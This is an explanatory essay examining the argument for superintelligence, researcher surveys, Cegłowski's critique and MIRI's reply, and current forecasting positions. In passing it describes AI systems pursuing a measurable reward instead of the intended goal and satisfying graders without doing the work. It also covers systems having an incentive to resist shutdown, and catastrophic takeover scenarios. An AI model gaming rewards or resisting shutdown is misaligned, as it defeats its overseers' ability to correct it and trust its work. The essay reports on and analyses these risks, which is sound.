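# Why technical audiences find superintelligence arguments unconvincing, and which objections hold up

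## The argument for superintelligence, link by link

Superintelligence means an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists, but some researchers and company leaders expect one within a few years. Many engineers and machine learning researchers have heard their reasons and remain unpersuaded. The two sides often argue about different things, because the case for superintelligence combines several claims, some of which could be true even if others are false. A person can think such a machine is possible and still doubt that today's methods will lead to it, or that it will arrive as soon as predicted.

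The usual definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counted wisdom and skill with people among these fields, as well as creative work in science. A system that proves theorems beyond any living mathematician but manages a project badly does not meet this definition. Bostrom left open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious. He excluded companies and the scientific community, although they can do things no individual can, because they are not single intellects and do worse than a single brain at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

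### Good's argument

The core idea predates the definition. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design one better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Müller (2020) quotes this proviso in full in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

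Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build a superintelligent machine before 2000, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, but no one did. He also guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which fairly describes today's leading AI systems.

Good doesn't explain how to build the first machine in his argument, or what its very intelligent successors could do outside a laboratory. The modern argument addresses both questions. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, summarizes it as three predictions: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, superintelligence will quickly follow, and the world will change radically soon after that. This section divides the argument a little more finely, into five links.

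1. Machines can exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.
2. Present methods, or near extensions of them, will get there.
3. AI that does AI research will speed up AI progress.
4. Superior ability turns into power and rapid change.
5. This happens within years.

The argument doesn't strictly need every link. If AI research never speeds itself up, human researchers might still reach superintelligence later. But the early dates in link 5 depend heavily on links 2 and 3, so anyone who doubts the methods or the feedback loop usually has reason to doubt the dates too.

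### Whether such a machine is possible at all

Link 1 is a claim about what can exist, and it specifies no date or method. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) gives two arguments for the weaker half of the claim, that machines can match people. The first is that the brain appears to consist of parts that behave and interact according to laws. If engineers could simulate those parts closely enough, the simulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it faster.

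The argument that machines could surpass human intelligence needs one more premise, which is that human brains are not already at the limit of what is possible. Chalmers sees little reason to think they just happen to be at that limit. Even a hostile critic can grant this premise. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk at a web conference in Zagreb that mocks the whole idea of superintelligence, offers a comparison with speed. Before industry, a cheetah might have seemed like the fastest thing possible. Motorcycles were possible even then, although evolution had no path from cheetahs to motorcycles.

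Some philosophers object that a machine could copy all our behaviour and still understand nothing. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. That seems right for this question, because a system that produces superhuman science will change the world whether or not it understands what it is doing. An objection that is harder to dismiss is that intelligence may not be one quantity. Müller complains that Bostrom and the inventor Ray Kurzweil seem to treat it as a single scale without discussing the matter at length.

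Chalmers repairs the argument by replacing "intelligence" with two abilities. The first, G, helps its owner build systems with still more G; programming might be an example. The second, H, is some ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If increases in G lead to further increases in G, and H rises whenever G rises far enough, then H will take off too. The repair works, but it makes the argument depend on which abilities rise together, which is a question of fact. Chalmers suspects that skill at calculation may follow intelligence more closely than wisdom does.

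### How current models are made

In 2010, Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he said human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. Link 2 has changed the most since then, because there are now specific methods to argue about. The argument relies mainly on four of them.

**Pretraining** comes first. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. It takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece (a word or part of a word). Developers run it over a very large body of mostly human writing, and at each position they adjust the values slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually comes next. The model's error is called the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct piece. A probability of one in two gives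 a loss of about 0.7 at that position, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. To reach a low loss across physics papers, court judgments and computer code, a model has to learn a good deal about all of them. Pretraining produces a predictor of text, which developers then tune to follow instructions.

**Reinforcement learning** trains the model on its own attempts. For example, the model might write a hundred versions of a program, six of which pass a set of tests. Training makes outputs like those six more likely and outputs like the failures less likely, and the process repeats over many tasks. Because the reward comes from the tests rather than from human examples, the model can find solutions that nobody has written down.

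The method works best on tasks whose results a computer can check quickly and automatically, such as formal proofs or code with tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the method has therefore driven gains in mathematics and coding, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, as when a scientist picks a new research direction. Developers are trying to extend it to more kinds of task. The blog post *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) describes companies that hire, for example, an expert in cross-border leveraged buyouts to design a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and criteria for success. AI labs buy thousands of these environments. An expert's criteria are a looser check than a proof checker, though, and a model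 can satisfy them without doing the job well.

**Longer reasoning** means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each step becomes part of the model's input for the next, so it can break up a problem, detect a mistake and try another route. Reinforcement learning strengthens the kinds of reasoning that tend to end in correct answers.

Testing models without written reasoning gives a rough idea of how much that reasoning adds. Researchers often measure ability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the 50% horizon without written reasoning at roughly three minutes for models such as GPT-5.5, and finds that it has doubled about once a year since 2019. Williams gives a doubling time of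 three to four months since 2024 for certain software tasks on which models are allowed to reason at length. The two measurements use different tasks, so the gap between them is only suggestive.

**Agents** are models that use tools. An ordinary program runs the model in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a file edit, and the program carries it out and returns the result. The model then reads the result and writes its next command. A firm can run many agents at once. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have thousands working at the same time on the companies' own processes and products.

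Link 2 holds that more of all this, with familiar improvements, is enough. It needs what Chalmers calls an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody knows how to improve that method to produce greater intelligence. Machine learning looks far more extendible, and the strongest support for this impression comes from mathematics. Williams recounts that in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with its model Claude, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the subject.

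The abilities of present systems are also uneven. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who expects superintelligence by 2030, says that these systems are still worse than humans at almost everything, and that a model able to solve the most prized problems in mathematics cannot do his video editor's job. Link 2 therefore depends heavily on the phrase "near extensions". Someone who thinks the missing abilities need a discovery that hasn't been made yet can be impressed by all of these results and still reject the link.

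### From better research to a changed world

Link 3 adds feedback. AI research is itself cognitive work, so better AI should speed up AI research. This assumes what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more capable than the last, capability doubles in a little over seven generations and goes on doubling. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement levels off at about 21%, however many generations there are. AI improves AI in both cases, but only the steady gains lead to superintelligence.

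METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has now produced some direct evidence on this point by examining Anthropic from the inside. Williams reports from that assessment that Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that most of the acceleration is probably due to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. A single doubling of pace is also not an intelligence explosion, in which each step comes faster than the last because speed-ups keep producing further speed-ups. Some sceptics, including Ramez Naam in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), doubt this link in particular.

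Link 4 concerns the effects of superintelligence outside the laboratory. Electricity took decades to change how people live, but proponents expect superintelligence to do so almost at once, perhaps producing a century of technological progress in ten years. They also expect it to have power, meaning the ability to get its way against opposition. Neither follows from intelligence alone. The Zagreb talk on Idle Words points out that Stephen Hawking could not have used his intelligence to get a reluctant cat into its carrier, and that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would be centuries away from making a chip. The island is the better example because it shows how much human ability depends on tools, suppliers and other people, though it applies less to a machine that is connected to all of those from the start.

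Link 5 gives the date, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive and decades for each step after that, and still thought the conclusion worth taking seriously. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) gives 2030 as the latest date and the coming year as plausible. Even people who agree on much else disagree about timing. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a conversation between the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil. It reports their estimates of the chance of an intelligence explosion that surpasses every human expert before 2029 as above 50% for Kokotajlo and around 20% for Erdil.

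Williams, a sceptic himself, thinks the best sceptical arguments all give reasons to expect slower progress, patchier abilities and more gradual change, but not to doubt that AI is moving towards superintelligence.

### The separate claim of danger

The five links don't establish that superintelligence would be bad. That conclusion also requires the claim that the system's goals need not match ours. Bostrom calls the principle behind this claim the orthogonality thesis. It holds that a system's capability and its goals are independent, so great intelligence does not guarantee good intentions. Müller notes that an older tradition in ethics, going back to Kant, held instead that a more rational being would also see more clearly what is right. Mismatched goals are a practical concern with current training because developers reward what they can measure, and a model may learn to pursue the measure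 instead of what they intended. Combined with link 4, a mismatch of goals could be catastrophic. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of a disastrous outcome at 50% if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. A person can accept all five links and still expect a friendly machine. Rejecting link 5 also leaves room to worry about superintelligence in the 2050s.

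### Where the common objections land

| Objection | What it attacks | What follows if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is not one quantity that a machine could have more of | Link 1 | Machines may pass humans at some tasks and never at others |
| Models only remix their training data | Link 2 | Real discovery needs a different method |
| Training data will run out | Link 2 | Progress slows unless models can learn from something else |
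| Small errors pile up over long chains of reasoning | Link 2 | Language models reach a ceiling on long tasks |
| Skill at checkable tasks does not carry over to judgement | Links 2 and 3 | AI excels at proofs and code, while people still steer research |
| Each advance is harder than the last, and experiments need scarce computing power | Link 3 | AI helps research along, but the speed-up fades |
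| Intelligence is not power | Link 4 | Factories, laws and human consent set the pace of change |
| People have predicted this for sixty years | Link 5 | The dates deserve little trust, whatever the direction |
| A truly intelligent system would have sensible goals | The claim of danger | Superintelligence may arrive and be harmless |

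## What technical people say when asked

In surveys and interviews, technical people most often object to link 2 because they doubt that today's methods lead to general intelligence. Far fewer think a machine could never achieve it. Most of this evidence dates from 2025 or earlier, before AI's mathematical results of 2026.

The surveys mostly ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of superintelligence. Definitions vary, but AGI usually means an AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do. Anyone who doubts that AGI is coming will presumably doubt superintelligence too.

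### Answers from 2016 and 2022

Grace (2017) reports in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?* that the research project AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers in 2016 how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are "due to misunderstandings of AI research". Most of the 118 people who answered blamed misunderstanding to a large extent. AI Impacts also asked the researchers to name the most important misunderstandings, and 74 did.

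Grace thought the three leading types of answer amounted to the view that AI looks impressive in a few examples, but those examples are a large share of what it can do, and it often fails on slight variations of them. On this view, people must specify every problem very precisely, nobody knows how to make AI general, and even building a machine that could live successfully as a rat seems wildly ambitious.

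Grace admits that the question was vague, since "people's concerns" could mean a professor's worry about badly specified goals or the fear of killer robots in a newspaper story. She also suspected that researchers, who tend to think nobody should worry about something decades away, wrongly assume that anyone who is worried must expect it soon. That explanation fits 2016 better than 2026, when many proponents do expect superintelligence within a few years.

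Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers in February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Three-quarters said at some point in the interview that advanced AI would arrive eventually. Of these, 32% gave a date within 50 years and 40% a date 50 to 200 years away, and some gave more than one answer. Another 22% of the interviewees said it would never happen, most often because they could not see current progress leading to it, which is more a doubt about methods than a claim that such a machine is impossible.

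Gates also presented them with two arguments that AI could be dangerous: that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. In each case, 55 of the 97 accepted the argument at some point in the conversation. People who rejected the shutdown argument mostly replied that designers would not give a system such an objective, or that humans would be supervising it. These counts are approximate because one person did most of the coding and Gates skipped some questions when an interviewee seemed uninterested.

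### Surveys from 2024 and 2025

The most quoted figure comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. AAAI (2025) collected 475 responses for a report on the future of the field. Academics made up 67% of the respondents and corporate researchers 19%. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

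TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* presents the 76% figure as a share of all 475 people. But AAAI let respondents choose their topics, and only 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on AI with a physical body, so fewer than 475 people probably answered this question. Scaling means using more computing power and data. A person could think that won't be enough and still expect AGI soon from scaling plus one or two new ideas.

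According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report, written by 24 researchers, found that current systems struggle with long-term planning, cannot learn continuously and lack a human-like memory for events. Many respondents also expected a different kind of technique to be necessary. Of those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62% thought human-level reasoning would need to be at least half symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

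Severin Field tested individual objections in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He drew them from 42 of Gates's interviews and emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He received 111 responses. Field defined AGI as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists, which is close to superintelligence in those subjects. The last three columns give average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

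| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
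| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Safety researchers differ from the other groups on almost every item, but there were very few of them. Their averages are all multiples of one-seventh, and industry's are all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests about seven safety researchers and fourteen people from industry. With so few respondents, the difference between academics and industry is too small to mean much.

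*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest survey. It analysed replies given in June and July 2024 by 4,260 people who had posted AI papers online. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3.4% named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, while 5.1% named hype and nearly a quarter named some form of misuse or overuse.

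O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. Their results only partly support this, since 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. A researcher can expect AGI and still worry more about fraud next year, but answers to a question that allows only one worry don't show this. Respondents' main worries were still related to their views on AGI. Among people who did not think AGI inevitable, 10% gave hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who did.

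In *Why They Disagree* (first released December 2025, revised September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied what people argue in public. They analyzed interviews from April 2018 to March 2026 on the Lex Fridman podcast, which has many technical guests. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and label each premise as a fact, forecast, cause, definition or value. They then used the models to compare optimists with pessimists and look for premises that contradicted each other.

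Claims about causes made up 40% of the basic disagreements about existential risk, and forecasts made up 26%. Facts about the present made up only 19%, although they were 39% of the premises. So the guests mostly agreed on what AI can do now and disagreed about what will follow from it. The optimists' leading argument, made by ten speakers, was that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Another was that AI lacks dangerous drives because people design it, whereas evolution shaped animals. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of the profession, but these arguments closely resemble those that researchers gave in private.

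### Which objections come up most

Each survey asked something different, so any ranking is rough. In order of how often they appear, the main objections are:

1. **Present methods won't produce general intelligence, or won't do so soon.** This was the main theme in 2016, the usual reason for "never" in 2022 and the majority view in AAAI's survey.
2. **AI is a tool that people design and control.** More than a third of Field's respondents agreed with one version or another, and Gates heard it often.
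3. **Other harms matter more.** Seventeen of Gates's interviewees raised misuse as a bigger problem, and misuse leads the worries that O’Donovan and colleagues collected.
4. **The claims are hype.** Few people put this first, but it recurs in free-text answers. One of Field's respondents complained that proponents "extrapolate naively from a graph".

Only the first of these is an objection to superintelligence itself, since a person could hold any of the others and still think superintelligence is coming. People rarely raised doubts about the feedback loop (link 3) or the step from ability to power (link 4), but the questions gave them little occasion to do so.

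### How far to trust the surveys

Response rates to these surveys were low, at 7.6% for O'Donovan and colleagues and about 10% for Field, and the people who replied may be unusual in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Field worries that people already interested in safety were more likely to answer.

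Selection can greatly affect survey results. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when the audience at a Harvard event on the subject was asked a similar question before the event began, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. The audience had chosen to attend, but the wording, answer format and date also differed, so selection doesn't explain the whole gap. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* argues that selection also affects the views of AI safety leaders, because people who think AGI is far away have less reason to join the field.

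O'Donovan and colleagues also object to the framing of the 2023 survey. AI Impacts, which they describe as focused on existential risk, ran the survey and asked researchers for the probability of extinction. In their view, this framing treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how unsure they are. The complaint is reasonable, but an open question about worries is also biased towards familiar, immediate concerns.

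Newer surveys are under way. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a panel that answered questions in April and May 2026 about when rapid progress might come and how it would affect people. But none of the surveys described here measures how doubters reacted to the results of late 2026, so the share who would now reject link 2 could be much lower than 76%.

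### Why the argument lands badly

Many engineers encountered the argument as philosophy. Bostrom, Chalmers and Good set out its main parts between 1965 and 2010, before anyone had trained a large language model, so they could not answer two questions engineers normally ask: which component of a real system would improve, and what measurement would show it. Field cites the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical one, which considers very advanced systems in the limit and accepts thought experiments about things no current system could do. Gates found that machine learning researchers preferred technical material written by their peers.

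Field suggests that much of the doubt comes from unfamiliarity. For example, 63% of the respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", or knew only the name. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. People who knew the idea better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. The opinion could also affect familiarity, because people who already find the risk plausible have more reason to read about it.

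Field also had respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about technology or AI, and their opinions barely changed. A few pages is a weak test, and about half of the interviewees Gates contacted months later said their conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Still, if people doubted mainly because they lacked knowledge, the reading should have changed their opinions more.

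Daily experience probably matters at least as much. Outsiders mostly see a model's best results, while people who build with it also see confident wrong answers and tasks that worked yesterday but fail today. Grace's respondents described this in 2016, and it is still true of far more capable systems. This experience is evidence of how reliable models are now, but it is weaker evidence about the future because today's failures don't show how fast models are improving.

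Technical people also remember earlier predictions. One of Field's respondents compared a forecast based on growing computing power to Ray Kurzweil's books, which the respondent read as arguing that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would think like a human. Good's guess that a superintelligent machine would be built before 2000 is another such prediction.

Some also distrust the people making the case, many of whom run or work for companies that sell AI. O'Donovan and colleagues use the phrase "distance lends enchantment" for the idea that people close to a technology are less certain about it than people one step removed, and they think their survey supports this. The survey shows most clearly that researchers have many different worries, which doesn't mean that each researcher is unsure. Researchers in firms were more likely than those elsewhere to name hype as their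 main worry (7% against 4%), so industry staff don't simply repeat their employers' claims.

### Cegłowski's talk and MIRI's reply

All of these reactions appear in a talk that Maciej Cegłowski, the web developer behind Idle Words, gave in Zagreb in 2016. New readers still find the talk, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended it in June 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the dangers of superintelligence since long before language models, answered his points one at a time in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017).

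Cegłowski judges the argument both on its merits, which he calls the "inside view", and by the people who make it, the "outside view". In his example of the outside view, people in robes come to your door and argue brilliantly that a UFO will land in two years. You may be unable to refute them, but everything else about them suggests a cult, and Cegłowski thinks you should trust that impression.

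Cegłowski's inside objections, which are about machines, start from the claim that progress in AI came from pouring huge amounts of data into fairly simple networks. He argues that these networks contain no part that someone could repeatedly improve to make the whole better at improving itself. Similarly, a surgeon cannot become ever more skilled by operating on the part of his own brain that is good at surgery. MIRI replies that software differs from brains in this respect. A program that finds a faster way to do its own arithmetic can install the change, restart and run faster, or it can copy itself. Cegłowski was right about the importance of data, but METR's finding that AI probably caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that models can help to build better models without the kind of part he describes.

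He also argues that minds need a childhood, with years of contact with the world and other people that a machine could not rush. MIRI answers that machines can pool experience. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day for 20 years sees about 100,000, and MIRI reckons Britain's health service handles that many in under four hours. A system trained on one year of its records would therefore have the equivalent of fifty thousand years of practice. Pooling works for knowledge that is already in the records, but it helps less with anything that takes time to find out, such as whether a new drug prevents heart attacks over ten years.

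MIRI largely concedes one of Cegłowski's objections. He says that people who cannot build a secure webcam have no hope of writing flawless ethics into a machine on the first attempt. MIRI agrees that nobody should try, and proposes building systems that have limited tasks and tolerate mistakes.

Cegłowski's outside objections are about the people who believe in superintelligence. He calls the belief a religion for people who would never join one, with an all-powerful being, an urgent deadline, appeals for money and four routes to immortality. He says it makes people grandiose, because they multiply tiny probabilities by trillions of future lives and nothing else seems worth doing. He also says it tempts them to seize power before a machine does. His main example was Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator and now leads OpenAI.

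Some of this may be a fair description of Silicon Valley, but it has little bearing on whether superintelligence will arrive. MIRI gives the example of a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and another who says that 2 + 2 = 5. Both are equally easy to mock, so mockery can't show which of them is right. Showing that a statement implies 0 = 1 can, because that works only against the false one.

Probability makes the point more exact. Someone's belief is evidence for a claim to the extent that they would be more likely to hold it if the claim were true than if it were false:

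odds after hearing the belief = odds before × (chance of the belief if the claim is true ÷ chance of the belief if it is false)

Suppose excitement and high salaries would lead 60% of AI company staff to predict superintelligence whether or not it was coming. Their predictions would then not be evidence either way. If instead 80% would predict it when it was coming and 40% when it was not, a prediction would be twice as likely if superintelligence was coming, so hearing one should move even odds to two to one. The same reasoning applies to doubters. If irritation with marketing would lead 60% of engineers to dismiss the idea in either case, their dismissal isn't evidence either. Finding a bad cause for a belief is a reason to give the believer's word less weight, but it doesn't support the opposite belief.

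The outside view is still useful. Most predictions of imminent transformation have failed, so it makes sense to start with a low estimate, and someone with no time to study the arguments may have little else to go on. MIRI agrees that an idea's strangeness counts against it at first, but argues that this matters less once a person has examined the arguments. In its example, someone who bet against the Wright brothers because so many earlier people had wrongly believed they could fly would have lost, but studying the engineering might have led them to the right answer.

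One of Cegłowski's outside objections belongs with the inside ones because it is about evidence. He calls AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it is fun to think about and, with 2016 technology, impossible to test by experiment. MIRI conceded that the difficulty of testing predictions was "a huge problem". The problem is smaller now that researchers can measure how long a task a model can complete and how much it speeds up work on its successor.

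MIRI ended its reply with a list of cruxes, claims that would change its mind if they proved false. They included the claims that a system can grow in power without growing in benevolence, and that AI can improve itself in a feedback loop whose doubling time is closer to weeks than to years.

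## Three positions held today

People who argue publicly about superintelligence in late 2026 hold roughly three positions. One group expects it within a few years. Another thinks present methods cannot produce it, although its members disagree about what those methods lack. A third expects AI to keep improving quickly, but thinks self-improvement, superhuman ability and social change will come more slowly and less evenly than the first group predicts. The groups are loose, and their members differ on some steps in the argument.

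| Link | Superintelligence within years | New ideas needed | Fast progress, slower change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines can exceed the best humans | Accept | Most accept | Accept |
| 2. Present methods, or near extensions, will get there | Accept | Reject | Leave open |
| 3. AI research by AI speeds up progress | Accept, and expect the speed-ups to build | Doubt it for present systems | Take it seriously, but expect less |
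| 4. Ability turns into power and rapid change | Accept | Divided | Accept the change, doubt the speed |
| 5. This happens within years | Accept, with different dates | Reject, or give wide ranges | Doubt |

### Superintelligence within years

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo leads, has set out this position in the most detail. Its best-known work is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI takes over programming, then research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. *AI 2027* predicted that superhuman AI would change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. It has two endings, one in which developers slow down and one in which they race.

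The group's case now relies heavily on METR's study of Anthropic. METR put the company's speed-up at about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. They stress that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power for experiments.

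Part of Lifland and colleagues' argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. They calculate that if AI's research judgement keeps improving at its recent rate, without accelerating further, a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably exist by the end of 2027. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Projecting Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI already does gives late 2027, and projecting self-reports of how much AI speeds up work gives mid-2028. The results are fairly close, but METR's estimate and the automation figures describe the same company, and they concede that self-reports may be too optimistic.

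All of them now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They think companies are not on track to give such a system the right goals, and that letting a system with the wrong goals design its successors would be extremely dangerous. They want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

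Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, originated the claim that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. Its researcher Tom Davidson built a simple model of the feedback loop, which Lifland and colleagues use as one of their checks. The model puts superintelligence about a year away, but only if AI can keep accelerating through better software, without more chips. Forethought also takes a broader view of the danger, and its 2025 essay *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* covers new weapons and AI-assisted dictatorship as well as systems with the wrong goals.

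Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, are the most pessimistic members of this group. Their 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky treats the proof as a warning sign because, he writes, people had for three decades named it in advance as the result that would signal dangerously advanced AI. After earlier results, he grants, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it.

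Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which includes making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has a million tons of uranium at 15% enrichment. Weapons-grade uranium is 90% enriched, so the stock isn't deadly yet, but the same production line might reach that level. He gives no date, only "the unpredictably immediate future". People chose the problem beforehand, which rules out one kind of cherry-picking but doesn't show how far the skill extends to work that nobody can test.

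The forecasters have been fairly open about what makes them change their dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) begins with a reminder that they had promised to revise in both directions, and *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reported that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. Their preferred measure, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), is coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. They subtract 1 from this number, so that no help counts as zero, and estimate how quickly the remainder doubles. If the uplift were 1.5 and the remainder doubled every six months, the remainder would grow from 0.5 to 2 in a year, giving an uplift of 3. If the doubling stalled, they would move their dates later.

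Better forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive would not reassure Yudkowsky and Soares much, because they fear what will happen no matter when it arrives. Going by MIRI's 2017 list of cruxes, good evidence that AI systems become more benevolent as they become more powerful would weaken their case.

### New ideas needed

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, thinks today's systems don't understand the physical world. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun considers large language models a dead end. He left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist to found AMI Labs, which is working on "world models" that predict how the world will change in response to an action. A system with a good world model could compare several sequences of actions before it moved and choose one that reaches its goal.

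At an event in Seoul on 12 October 2026 (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*), LeCun noted that AI can prove theorems and pass professional exams, but robots still struggle with household tasks that a ten-year-old can do without training. He thinks the next breakthrough will come from systems that can predict and act in the physical world.

LeCun supports this with some arithmetic, which appears in IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion pieces of text at about three bytes each, which comes to somewhat under 100 terabytes and is nearly all the public text on the internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second:

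16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has already taken in about as much raw data through sight alone as the largest models have in training. LeCun concludes that training on text will never be enough for human-level AI. The comparison doesn't prove this, because most visual data is repetitive, with one second looking much like the next, and people who are blind from birth grow up fully intelligent without it. The argument also concerns only text, and LeCun accepted in Seoul that current models capture knowledge from images and video too.

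LeCun's newest evidence is an experimental study that he and Randall Balestriero released on 29 October, which Cadot (2026) covers in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. They say it shows that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That would be a good reason to doubt that size matters most, although it is still some way from a robot that can clear a table.

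박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes another remark from the Seoul event. LeCun said that current AI merely replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. By then OpenAI had released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, but the Riemann proof was still more than five weeks away. His exception is important because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. LeCun nevertheless expects AI to advance gradually across many fields, with no sudden superhuman system, and he opposes calls to slow down.

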